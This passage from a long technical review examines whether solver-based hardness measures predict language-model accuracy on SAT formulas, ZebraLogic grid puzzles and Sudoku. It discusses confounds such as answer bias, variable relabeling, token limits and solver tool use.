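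Formulas with equal clause counts can still differ in other ways. Verma notes that the number of variables, input length and clause width varied between Jiang and Cai's families. For example, a graph of ten vertices with three edges each produces 40 clauses with 15 variables and 120 literals, while a graph of five vertices with four edges each produces 40 clauses with 10 variables and 160 literals. Jiang and Cai also found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one answer. They compared whole families and left for later work whether individual formulas that require more solver effort are also harder for models.

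*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) evaluates newer models. In one of its tests, models must write full proofs for 300 problems from eight families. A program accepts a step only if it follows logically from at most five earlier lines. After automatic repair of syntax errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 72% of the problems, GPT-5.2 53% and Claude Opus 4.5 44%.

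The best models solved nearly all the problems made of chains of implications. They did worse on Tseitin formulas and on a version of the pigeonhole problem. No model reached 40% on subset cardinality problems, where one set of constraints requires at least half of certain variables to be true and another allows at most half. Size doesn't explain this pattern, because several of the easier families had larger problems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that models and resolution are both good at finding local contradictions but bad at arguments that require adding up many constraints.

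This fits the proof-length account only in part. Arkoudas and Batzoglou deliberately kept the problems small, and each has a resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps, so the models failed on problems that a solver could refute quickly. The problems seem to have been difficult because a model had to discover a counting or parity argument, which resolution also lacks on large formulas. If so, problem families that are hard for resolution may often be hard for models too, even though proof length does not predict which individual problems a model gets wrong.

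### Verma's test

Verma compared Tseitin formulas on random expanders with those on ladders. On an expander, each vertex has three edges and produces four clauses, so the clause density is always 8/3, or about 2.67. The ladders have nearly the same density and no clause longer than three literals. Verma also included random unsatisfiable formulas with a density of about 6, which are easy for solvers at these sizes. The table shows the median number of conflicts that the solver Glucose needed.

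| Variables (approximate) | Expander | Ladder | Random, unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 11 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 16.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 43.5 |

At 60 variables, expander formulas required on average 51 times as many conflicts as ladder formulas. Five other clause-learning solvers also needed more conflicts on expanders, with ratios from 32 to 227 at that size. CryptoMiniSat was not one of the five.

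Verma then tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 on 243 smaller formulas each. The formulas were 60 expanders, 60 ladders, 60 random unsatisfiable formulas, 60 random satisfiable ones with a density of about 3, and three pigeonhole formulas. The models only had to answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and a missing answer counted as wrong.

| Accuracy | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
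|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Ladder minus expander | +20 points | −32 points | +17 points |

If proof length predicted model failure, every model would be more accurate on ladders, but Llama 4 was much less accurate on them. Across all three models, accuracy was 1.7 points higher on ladders (p = 0.74), and the true average gap could be anywhere from about −8 to +12 points. The differences between models are more informative than this average. The 95% intervals for the gap are roughly +4 to +36 points for Llama 3.3 and −48 to −16 for Llama 4, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

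Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the correlation between a correct answer and the logarithm of the conflict count was +0.15, so models were right slightly more often when the solver needed more conflicts. Differences between the families probably explain much of this, since the random formulas needed the fewest conflicts and the models got most of them wrong.

### What the models were doing

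The ratio of 51 does not apply to the formulas used in the model tests. Verma tested accuracy on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, and the Tseitin formulas among them had at most about 24. At those sizes, a solver needed only about 3.5 times as many conflicts for expanders as for ladders, and it solved both easily. Verma chose small formulas because accuracy is close to its minimum on larger ones. The result shows that a modest difference in solver effort did not predict accuracy, but leaves open whether a large difference would.

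Theorems about proof length don't show whether a particular small formula is hard, because they describe how proofs grow as formulas get large. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that large random formulas with a density of 6 need exponentially long resolution proofs, and Verma's random formulas were easy only because they were small.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret as signs of reasoning. All the Tseitin formulas were unsatisfiable, so accuracy on them is how often a model answered "unsatisfiable". Llama 4 called essentially every random formula satisfiable, although a program that counts clauses could have separated the satisfiable formulas from the unsatisfiable ones. Its better score on expanders shows that it answered "unsatisfiable" more often there, but it may not have found more contradictions.

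Satisfiable twins would have helped, like the pairs that Zhang and colleagues used to expose one-sided answers. They are easy to make for Tseitin formulas because changing one vertex's label makes the sum of the labels even, which guarantees a solution if the graph is connected. A graph with 16 vertices and 24 edges would give two 64-clause formulas that differ in only four clauses, one with no solutions and the other with 512.

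Missing answers also add noise. Mistral Large 3 gave no readable verdict for 29% of the formulas, including 58% of the random satisfiable ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave none for 78% of the formulas, so Verma left it out of the main analysis. Including it would raise the average gap only to +2.5 points. None of the three models in the accuracy test was among the strongest available when the study appeared in July 2026.

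The two graph types also look different in the text. Each ladder has four corner vertices with only two edges, and these produce eight two-literal clauses, about 20% of the clauses at the tested sizes. Expanders have no two-literal clauses. A model could respond to these shorter clauses, or to the ladder's regular pattern, without being affected by proof length. Verma worked alone. The thresholds for success come from a written plan, but Verma says nothing can prove that the plan for the accuracy test predates the results. The code and the measurements for each formula are public, so other researchers can rerun the analysis.

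### The relabeling test

Verma's most striking result comes from rewriting formulas without changing their logic. Verma wrote five pigeonhole formulas, with three to seven holes, in the usual order, then made 15 more versions of each by renumbering the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. These changes can't affect whether a formula is satisfiable or how long its shortest resolution proof is, because renaming the variables turns a proof of one version into a proof of another.

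Llama 3.3 correctly called all five original formulas unsatisfiable, but its accuracy fell to 6.7% on the relabeled versions. The largest original, which has 56 variables and which Glucose needed 7,100 conflicts to solve, looks hard for a solver and easy for a model only if the relabeled results are ignored. Llama 4 got all five originals wrong and improved on the relabeled versions of only one.

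Llama 3.3 may have memorized the answer to the standard pigeonhole formula from its training data. Verma tested this with 48 satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly labeled 18.8% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas with the same size and density. The difference suggests some recognition of the pattern, but the error rate should have been much higher if the pattern alone determined the answer.

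With only five base formulas, even if accuracy drops on all five, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625. The size of the drop matters more than the p-value. If renumbering can change accuracy by 93 points, comparisons between two families of formulas are unreliable unless each formula is tested in several random numberings. Verma renumbered only the pigeonhole formulas, so the ladder and expander results lack this check.

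The test also separates proof length from solver effort. Renumbering a formula doesn't change the length of its shortest proof, but it can greatly change a solver's running time, as Brglez and colleagues found with equivalent formulas. A conflict count from one version of a formula is therefore an imprecise measure of hardness, even for the solver.

### Reasoning length

Verma found no consistent sign that models write more when a formula needs more search. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders, and Llama 4 wrote less on expanders than on ladders.

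Nemotron 3 Ultra is a better test because it reasons at length. Excluding runs that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, it used a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders. Within the expanders, token use rose somewhat with the number of conflicts (a correlation of 0.33), but the relation disappeared after Verma accounted for formula length.

A second run doubled the limit and used larger formulas, and Glucose needed between 183 and 11,579 conflicts on the expanders. This run therefore avoids the main weakness of the accuracy test. Nemotron used a median of 19,976 tokens on expanders and 17,889 on ladders, a 12% difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

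Nemotron had the most trouble with the formulas that were easiest for the solver. In the first run, it gave answers for 28 random unsatisfiable formulas. It used up the token limit on all 28 and got only one right. On logic grid puzzles, o1's reasoning did get longer as solver conflicts increased, but larger grids have both more conflicts and more text to work through.

### Easy formulas that models get wrong

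Models can also fail on formulas that are easy for solvers, as in the 2-SAT tests by Es-sebbani and colleagues, who later extended the tests from seven to ten models. They explain in their conference slides that they chose 2-SAT because, if a model fails on it, computational hardness can't be the reason.

The unsatisfiable formulas contain a loop of implications, with one chain leading from x to ¬x and another leading back. Guessing any variable in the loop soon leads a clause-learning solver to a conflict, and it needs only about two conflicts to finish the proof, however long the loop is. Yet GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell steeply as these formulas got longer. At 75 clauses, models did better when one chain was short and the other long than when both were about the same length, but this effect did not appear consistently at other sizes.

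Among satisfiable formulas of the same length, structure greatly affects how often the models find a solution. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B rarely solved the 50-clause formulas with tied variables, in which most variables must equal a free variable or its opposite. In a second family, pairs such as (x∨a)(x∨¬a) force some variables to take a particular value, and giving all the other variables the same value satisfies the remaining clauses. On 50-clause formulas from this family, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 98.3% of the time and Qwen3-Next-80B 76.7%. The families also differ in their number of solutions, so structure may not explain the whole gap, but both are easy for solvers.

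Es-sebbani and colleagues also added clauses unrelated to the main structure. For the formulas with tied variables, 20 structural clauses plus 30 unrelated ones could be easier than 50 structural clauses, so text length cannot be the only cause of difficulty. In their written reasoning, the models often identified which variables were equal but then kept rechecking them instead of replacing each group with a single variable.

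Changes that preserve the logic had mixed effects:

- Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy in every family. It helped with the tied variables, possibly because related clauses next to each other encouraged a model to settle on a wrong value early.
- Six fixed ways of wording the clauses, such as rules about locked doors or team members, gave similar results.
- Having a language model rewrite each clause as a short story lowered accuracy by about 25 points. An automatic check confirmed that most of the stories kept the meaning, but they were longer and made the clauses harder to pick out.
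- Adding a copy of a 50-clause formula under new names made it about as hard as a formula with 100 different clauses. A model that noticed the repetition could have reused its first solution.

### What a study needs to show

Verma concludes that researchers should show a link between solver hardness and model failure before relying on it. The weaknesses of the existing tests suggest what that would require.

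Solver effort has to differ on the formulas that the models receive. A ratio measured at 60 variables, or a theorem about very large formulas, is weak evidence about a test with 20 variables. The solvers should also include one that uses a different method. If CryptoMiniSat solves an expander formula as easily as a ladder formula, there is no reason to expect the expander formula to be harder for every other reasoner.

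Each hardness level needs satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas with the same length and clause widths, and models have to do better than guessing on both. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy may only reflect which kinds of text prompt a model to answer "unsatisfiable". Testing several versions of each formula with randomly renumbered variables guards against models relying on familiar patterns. The most direct comparison is between formulas of the same family and size that differ in solver effort.

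The result should also hold across several models, including current ones, and the samples must be large enough. When accuracy is near 50%, a study needs about 390 formulas per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Verma had 60 formulas per group for each model.

Finally, a study should require each verdict to come with evidence: a satisfying assignment for a satisfiable formula or, as in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's test, a machine-checked proof for an unsatisfiable one. If the checker accepts any sound step, a model could use a parity argument on a Tseitin formula. For a model that does this, the length of the shortest resolution proof is the wrong measure of the formula's difficulty.

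## Logic grid puzzles: one benchmark under different hardness mixes

In a logic grid puzzle, the model must fill in a whole grid, and only one grid is right. It therefore can't raise its score by habitually giving the same answer, as it can when it only has to call a formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable. ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles by Lin and colleagues, comes with separate scores for four puzzle-size groups, so we can calculate how a model would have done on a different mix of easy and hard puzzles. Other researchers have since made versions with irrelevant clues, larger grids or more conflicts, and some have let models call a solver.

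### Making a puzzle

In one ZebraLogic puzzle, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in a row of three houses. One drinks milk, one water and one tea. One likes photography, one cooking and one gardening. The clues amount to this:

1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
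6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Clue 4 places the cook directly to the left of Eric, the milk drinker, so Eric can't be in the first house. Clue 6 rules out the second house, so Eric is in the third and the cook is in the second. Clue 1 then leaves only the second house for Arnold, so Peter lives in the first house and drinks tea. The photographer can't be in the first house or be the cook, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener. The formula (N!)^M gives 216 candidate grids for three houses and three attributes, but solving the puzzle requires no guessing.

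To make a puzzle, a program fills in a grid at random and lists all the clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, using a SAT solver to check whether the remaining clues still allow only one grid, and puts the clue back if they don't. The program stops when every remaining clue is necessary, which leaves 10.4 clues on average.

When the program picks a clue to remove, it is more likely to pick a simple type, such as "The tea drinker lives in House 3", than an indirect one, such as "The musician does not drink tea". Lin and colleagues chose this weighting to shrink the list quickly while keeping the puzzles difficult. Removing direct clues first tends to leave puzzles in which the solver has to combine several weak clues. Since no remaining clue is redundant, a model that overlooks any of them is left with at least two possible grids.

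Of the 1,000 puzzles, 600 have fewer than a million candidate grids, few enough for a computer to try them all in seconds. But a single random guess per puzzle would solve only about 6.5% of the smallest size group and 2% of the whole benchmark, so ZebraLogic passes the check that Franco and Paull applied to Goldberg's formulas.

### The same answers under different mixes

The table shows accuracy by size group for o1, R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best among the models without special training for reasoning.

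| Size group | Candidate grids | Share of puzzles | o1 | R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 10³ | 32% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.7% |
| Medium | 10³ to 10⁶ | 28% | 92.1% | 95.7% | 28.9% |
| Large | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 20% | 78.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% |
| X-Large | over 10¹⁰ | 20% | 42.5% | 28.5% | 1.0% |

From these figures we can calculate the overall score on any mix of the four groups.

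| Mix | o1 | R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (32/28/20/20) | 81.0% | 78.7% | 36.2% |
| Equal weights | 77.5% | 74.0% | 29.7% |
| Small and Medium only | 94.8% | 97.2% | 58.7% |
| Large and X-Large only | 60.3% | 51.0% | 2.5% |

Weighting the size groups equally lowers every model's score but doesn't change the ranking. With only Small and Medium puzzles, R1 scores higher than o1. The two models tie when about 20% of the puzzles come from the two larger groups, compared with 40% in ZebraLogic.

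A slightly lower limit on puzzle size would have erased o1's lead. Lin and colleagues used every combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes, though six is no more natural a maximum than five. If they had stopped at five of each, the group accuracies imply 88.6% for o1 and 88.5% for R1, and if they had stopped at four, R1 would have led by about two points. These estimates are rough because they treat all sizes within a group as equally difficult.

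o1's overall lead could also be due to chance. It solved 23 more puzzles than R1 out of 1,000, which is about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. On the 600 smaller puzzles, R1 solved 14 more than o1, or about two standard errors. The clearest difference is on X-Large, where o1 solved 28 more puzzles out of 200, or about three standard errors.

o1 also had the advantage of three runs, and Lin and colleagues' description of this fits two procedures. If they kept the run with the highest total, the benefit was probably no more than about a point. If they counted a puzzle as solved when any of the three runs solved it, the benefit could be large. A model that solves 17% of X-Large puzzles per attempt would solve about 43% of them at least once in three independent attempts. Real attempts tend to fail on the same puzzles, so the true effect would be smaller.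 Either way, the extra runs can't explain R1's lead on the smaller puzzles.

In another experiment in the same study, GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles with one answer each. With 128 answers per puzzle, at least one was right for 69.1% of them. On Small puzzles this figure was 99.7%, but 128 random grids would include the right one about 81% of the time. On Medium puzzles random grids would succeed only about 2% of the time, while GPT-4o rose from 19.6% with one answer to 92.9% with 128, so it could find most of these solutions, but not reliably. With a majority vote among 32 answers, its overall score was 38.0%.

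The scoring rule can also change the hardness mix. Lin and colleagues also report the share of individual cells that each model filled in correctly, and by this measure R1 leads o1 by 80.5% to 78.7%. o1's cell accuracy is lower than its puzzle accuracy, even though every cell in a solved puzzle is correct. This can only happen if the score pools the cells from all puzzles, so that a 6×6 grid counts nine times as much as a 2×2 grid. X-Large puzzles then make up 36% of the score and Small ones 16%. R1 still leads because it got more cells right in the puzzles it failed to solve.

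### Search space and conflicts

Lin and colleagues measured a puzzle's hardness by the size of its search space and by the number of conflicts the Z3 solver encountered. Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than 10 million candidate solutions or more than 20 conflicts. Larger grids tend to have more of both, so we can't tell from these thresholds which measure affects a model's performance.

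The same ambiguity affects the evidence on reasoning length. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview, an early version of o1, used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict. On puzzles with more than about 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model had reached the limit of its reasoning capacity, which would fit its accuracy of only 17.0% on X-Large puzzles.

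A supplementary experiment in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test by keeping the grid size fixed. Each puzzle is a partly filled work schedule for seven people over seven days, with seven kinds of shift. Each person works every kind of shift once, and each day includes every kind once. Jeon and colleagues grouped 320 schedules by how often a simple solver had to backtrack. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 35.0% of those that needed no backtracking. It solved 21.2% of those with 5 to 19 backtracks, 23.8% with 20 to 49, and 25.0% with 50 to 149.

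Whether a schedule needed any backtracking apparently mattered more than how much it needed. But the drop after the first group is only about two standard errors, with 80 schedules per group, and the schedules may also differ in how many cells are already filled in. LLaDA-8B, which fills in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right, did much better overall. It failed on one of the 80 schedules that needed no backtracking and on 14 of the other 240.

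In nurse rostering, a related task, accuracy did fall steadily as the number of Z3 conflicts increased. GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's March 2026 model in its reasoning mode, solved 92.0% of rosters with at most one conflict and 77.6% of those with 10 to 31. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 73.6% to 8.0%. Rosters with more conflicts may also be larger, which could lower accuracy on its own. Still, a preference for one answer can't explain this decline, because the models had to produce a complete roster with a unique solution. Such a preference could explain the decline in Verma's tests of solver conflicts and verdicts.

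### More conflicts in similar grids

Jeon and colleagues also built ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of 500 grid puzzles from a generator designed to produce more conflicts. Its puzzles average 59.4 conflicts, compared with 28.9 in the original. The typical search space also grows from about 800,000 candidates to about 5 million, a small increase relative to the range across these grids. Part of the increase in conflicts comes from a larger share of big grids, since ZebraLogic-Hard has 125 puzzles in each size group.

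Jeon and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B on 30,000 puzzles from their generator. They then added a search procedure called Blackboard, which tries alternatives or takes back a value when the model's average confidence about the unfilled cells is low or drops. The table shows its accuracy on both sets.

| Size group | Original ZebraLogic | ZebraLogic-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Medium | 93.9% | 99.2% |
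| Large | 83.5% | 87.2% |
| X-Large | 58.5% | 75.2% |
| Overall, on each set's own mix | 85.6% | 90.4% |

In every size group, the model did better on ZebraLogic-Hard, the set with more solver conflicts, than on the original puzzles. The likely reason is that it had trained on puzzles from ZebraLogic-Hard's generator, while the original puzzles came from another generator and Jeon and colleagues had to convert them to their own format. BERT's accuracy on SimpleLogic similarly depended on which sampler produced its training data. A model's familiarity with a generator's puzzles can outweigh a doubling of solver conflicts.

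Without Blackboard, LLaDA-8B scores 80.9% on the original set and 78.4% on ZebraLogic-Hard. The 2.5-point drop comes entirely from ZebraLogic-Hard's larger share of big grids. If we weight the original's size groups equally, as in ZebraLogic-Hard, the model's score on the original falls to about 77.7%.

GPT-5.4 Thinking had no such training and scored 73.2% on ZebraLogic-Hard. Jeon and colleagues did not test it on the original puzzles, so we don't know how much the additional conflicts lowered its score. Strangely, it did better on Medium puzzles (84.8%) than on Small ones (76.8%), before falling to 72.8% on Large and 58.4% on X-Large.

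The difference between Small and Medium could be chance, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors. GPT-5.4 Thinking's 23% failure rate on the Small puzzles is harder to explain, since the much older o1 failed on only 3% of the Small puzzles in the original set. The prompt may be partly responsible, because the model had to output only a valid Markdown table, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every cell matches. Jeon and colleagues do not report how many of the tables were malformed. The wording of the clues may also have contributed, because a model trained on 30,000 examples learns exactly how to interpret each type of clue, while GPT-5.4 Thinking saw no worked example.

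Such problems would lower the scores on larger puzzles too. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed on 19% of the Small and Medium puzzles combined. If something unrelated to search caused it to fail on that share of puzzles in every group, its accuracy on the remaining puzzles would be about 90% for Large and 72% for X-Large. We can't tell whether this happened, but the failures on Small puzzles show that the overall score is a poor measure of how well the model searches. LLaDA-8B's lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is therefore hard to interpret too.

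### Irrelevant clues and larger grids

A puzzle can become more difficult for a model without becoming harder for a solver. Bruun and Smart (2025), in *MultiZebraLogic*, generated puzzles in nine Germanic languages and added irrelevant clues. Some are general facts, such as that snails are molluscs. Others resemble real clues but mention something outside the puzzle, such as where the person with glasses lives. These clues neither change the candidate grids nor rule any out, so a solver has no extra searching to do.

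Five irrelevant clues lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, by 15 points (standard error 7) on puzzles with four houses and five attributes. Averaged over all 18 puzzle sizes tested, the drop was only 3.2 points, because o3-mini solved most of the small puzzles with or without the irrelevant clues. A benchmark of only small puzzles would have shown little of the effect.

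Irrelevant clues explain only part of the difficulty of these puzzles. o3-mini solved 42% of the 4×5 puzzles with five irrelevant clues, compared with 88% of the original ZebraLogic's Large group, which includes that size. Removing the irrelevant clues would raise the score only to about 57%, although Bruun and Smart attribute the whole difference to them. Their generator also uses more kinds of clue, such as one that says a person does not live between two others. The wording may also have contributed. In about 11% of the 4×5 puzzles, an irrelevant clue about watching football appeared alongside the hobby of playing it, and Bruun and Smart later changed this because it could confuse a reader. All 4×5 puzzles have the same search space, so its size doesn't reflect any of these differences.

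The original set no longer leaves much room for improvement. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result on the set's official leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, achieved by o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort. That model was almost a year and a half old by then, so the leaderboard probably understates what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Even this score depends on the hardness mix. If all of o3-mini's failures were in the two larger groups, it solved about 79% of the puzzles there.

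Skaisgiris and colleagues created ZebraExtreme to extend the scale. Its 400 puzzles, made by the same basic method, have seven or eight houses and five to ten attributes, which gives from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to about 10⁴⁶ candidate grids. Without a solver, none of the models they tested solved more than 1.25% of the puzzles. But they tested only open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B scored zero because it reached the 30,720-token limit on every puzzle before answering. The results therefore don't show how much of ZebraExtreme a leading model could solve.

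### When a model can call a solver

Every puzzle in these benchmarks is easy for a solver, which was already used to check that each puzzle has only one solution. Models that can call a solver do far better on large grids. In *Logic.py*, Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral (2025) describe a system in which the model translates the puzzle into code and a constraint solver solves it. The model first describes the houses and their possible values, then writes a few lines of code for each clue. For a clue that the person who drinks a certain smoothie lives to the left of the person in a ranch-style home, the code picks out these two people and requires the first person's house number to be smaller than the second's. With this system, Llama 3.1 70B scored 91.4% on ZebraLogic, up from 24.9% on its own.

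Kesseli and colleagues point out that the model no longer searches for a solution and only has to reason about the clues. It translates each clue separately, so a larger grid mainly gives it more clues to translate, while the solver handles the larger number of candidate grids.

The benchmark mix matters less when a model uses a solver. Skaisgiris and colleagues paired Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, with a solver for exact cover problems, in which one selects options so that every item appears exactly once. The model scored 97.5% on Small, 99.6% on Medium, 97.5% on Large and 96.5% on X-Large puzzles, so reweighting the four groups could move its average by no more than about three points. For o1 without a solver, reweighting could move the average by up to 55 points.

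The remaining errors have little to do with search. Devstral failed on 21 of the 1,000 puzzles, and Skaisgiris and colleagues traced 18 of these failures to the translation. The model left out all the code in 6 cases and made other mistakes, such as omitting a required step, in 10. In the other 2, the clue was ambiguous. For example, one puzzle with only two houses has separate lists of pets and animals, and a cat appears in both. When a clue mentioned the person who has a cat, Devstral chose the wrong list, and the solver found no solution. The remaining 3 failures came from converting the solver's correct output back into the required format.

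The system can detect many translation errors because each puzzle has exactly one solution. If the solver finds no solution or several, the system prompts the model to revise its code. This check is especially effective on ZebraLogic, which removes clues until every remaining one is necessary, so leaving one out of the translation always allows a second solution. The check can still miss a mistranslated clue that produces a single wrong grid. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, allowing revisions raised accuracy from 92.7% to 95.0%. The check would not work as well on most practical problems, such as scheduling, because they have many acceptable solutions.

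Larger puzzles are still harder when a model has a solver. On ZebraExtreme, Devstral's score fell to 60.0%. GPT-OSS-20B scored highest, at 84.8%, solving 94.2% of the puzzles in the smaller of two size groups and 70.6% in the larger. Skaisgiris and colleagues compare these group results with those of *Logic.py*, but the groups do not match. The published averages are consistent with the group results only if the groups contain 240 and 160 puzzles for their own system and 200 each for *Logic.py*. It is safer to compare the overall scores, which are 84.8% for GPT-OSS-20B and 36.5% for *Logic.py*.

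Output limits distort several of these results. On the original ZebraLogic, Skaisgiris and colleagues allowed models 4,096 tokens, fewer than o1-preview used on average for its hidden reasoning alone. GPT-OSS-20B with a solver got only 33.5% of the X-Large puzzles right under this limit, but it did far better on the much bigger ZebraExtreme puzzles, where the limit was 30,720 tokens.

The token limit also reversed the ranking of two versions of Qwen3-30B. Without a solver, the version that reasons at length scored 35.5% on ZebraLogic, half the score of the version that answers more directly. Running out of tokens would explain this more simply than the suggestion by Skaisgiris and colleagues that long reasoning led the model to focus on irrelevant details. With a solver and the higher limit, the reasoning version did better on ZebraExtreme, scoring 60.3% compared with 46.8%.

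A symbolic solver helps only if the model can describe the problem to it. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested this with GPT-4o. They used the ZebraLogic leaderboard's split, which classes 28% of the puzzles as easy and the rest as hard.

| GPT-4o's method | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 77.9% | 8.9% | 28.2% |
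| Python with a solver, no example | 69.7% | 26.5% | 38.1% |
| Python with a solver, one example | 96.4% | 62.1% | 71.7% |

When GPT-4o wrote code for the solver without an example to follow, its accuracy tripled on hard puzzles but fell on easy ones, where it made more mistakes writing the code than solving the puzzle itself. One worked example that turned each sentence of the puzzle into a line of code removed most of these mistakes. With a similar example, the much weaker CodeLlama-13B solved 20.0% of the hard puzzles, more than twice as many as GPT-4o solved by reasoning in words.

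The advantage disappears when a problem needs little search but depends on facts the text doesn't state. On EntailmentBank, a set of problems about which conclusions follow from everyday and scientific statements, GPT-4o scored 81.8% when it reasoned in words and 27.4% when it had to write a program in the logic language Prolog. Grid puzzles are the opposite, since their clues state nearly everything and the solver has to combine them.

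## Sudoku: puzzle sets rated by how often a solver must guess

Logic grid puzzles vary in both size and solver conflicts, but a standard Sudoku always has 81 cells. The task is to fill the empty ones with digits from 1 to 9 so that no digit appears twice in any row, column or 3×3 box. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution. Some puzzles can be solved by applying the rules directly, while others force even a fast program to guess hundreds of times. Several puzzle sets use the number of guesses as a rating.

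### What counts as a guess

Two simple rules solve most easy puzzles. If a cell's row contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, its column contains 5, 6 and 7, and its box contains 8, the cell must be 9. Players call this a naked single. In a hidden single, the cell could hold several digits, but no other cell in its row, or in its column, or in its box can hold one of them. For example, if a row is missing a 5 and all but one of its empty cells lie in columns or boxes that already contain a 5, the 5 must go in the remaining cell.

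Suppose neither rule gives anything more, and four of the empty cells allow these digits:

| | Column 1 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 |
| Row 5 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

A solver with only these two rules has to guess. If it tries 3 in the lower right cell, the lower left cell must be 2 and the upper right cell must be 1, which leaves no digit for the upper left cell. The solver backtracks and replaces the 3 with 4. Had it tried 4 first, it would have guessed without backtracking, so the number of guesses and the number of backtracks can differ by luck.

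Experienced players don't need to guess here. If the upper left cell is 1, the upper right must be 3, and if it is 2, the lower left must be 3. Either way, the lower right cell can't be 3. Players call this pattern an XY-wing, and a solver that includes this rule would record no guess. A rating of zero guesses therefore means only that the solver's particular list of rules was enough.

In *Nerd Sniped*, the programmer t-dillon measured how much the list matters. The table compares a basic solver, which tries digits cell by cell in a fixed order, with SK_BFORCE2, one of the fastest solvers at the time.

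| Puzzle set | Basic solver, guesses per puzzle | SK_BFORCE2, guesses per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle set, 35 clues on average | 54 | 0 |
| 17-clue puzzles | 22,231,849 | 1.0 |
| Magictour, an older list of 1,465 hard puzzles | 1,371,525 | 15.4 |
| 376 of the hardest puzzles from a players' forum | 736,916 | 272 |

The 17-clue puzzles are by far the hardest set for the basic solver and the second easiest for SK_BFORCE2. Naked and hidden singles alone solve 45% of them, even though 17 is the fewest clues a puzzle with a unique solution can have. The basic solver misses hidden singles because it considers only which digits fit in a cell, not which cells are left for a digit. As t-dillon points out, the missing rule follows from the others by the pigeonhole principle, but that principle takes exponentially long to prove in resolution, so it takes much less work for the programmer to write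 the rule in.

The number of guesses also depends on which cell the solver guesses in. On the Magictour puzzles, guessing in the cell with the fewest options cut the basic solver's average from 1.4 million guesses to 647. A later version with more deduction rules averaged 12.7. Still more deduction reduced the guesses further but made the solver slower overall, so a guess count is only a rough measure of work.

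The number of guesses a solver must make is also a rough guide to how difficult a puzzle is for people. Pelánek (2014), in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, used data on hundreds of people and more than 1,700 puzzles, and traced difficulty to how complex the individual deductions are and how they depend on one another. Puzzles that need no guesses can differ greatly in either.

### A model trained on puzzles that need no guessing

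In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model only on Sudoku. They started with a public set of 3 million rated puzzles and kept the 1.9 million that their own solver could finish with seven common rules, including both kinds of singles and the XY-wing. The "search" in the title therefore means finding the next cell that the rules can fill, with no need to backtrack.

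Shah and colleagues trained the model, which had 42 million parameters, on 1.8 million puzzles and tested it on 100,000 others. It wrote each solution one cell at a time, giving the row, column and digit, and could not change a digit afterwards. The order of the cells in the training solutions greatly affected its results.

| Order of cells in training | Cells correct | Whole puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
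| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.6% | 7.2% |
| The order in which the solver filled them | 94.2% | 87.2% |

The best model solved 94.2% of the puzzles with beam search that kept the five most probable partial solutions at each step instead of one.

The model's mistakes were clustered because one wrong digit led to others. Without beam search, all the wrong cells (5.8%) were in the 12.8% of puzzles it failed, so about 45% of the cells in those puzzles were wrong. When the solver chose which cell to fill next, the model's cell accuracy rose to 99.0%, so most failures came from the model choosing a cell whose digit could not yet be deduced. The model was more likely to overlook cells determined by their box than cells determined by their row or column, a difference that no solver rating would reflect. Shah and colleagues suggest that the cause is the input format,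 which gives each cell's row and column but not its box.

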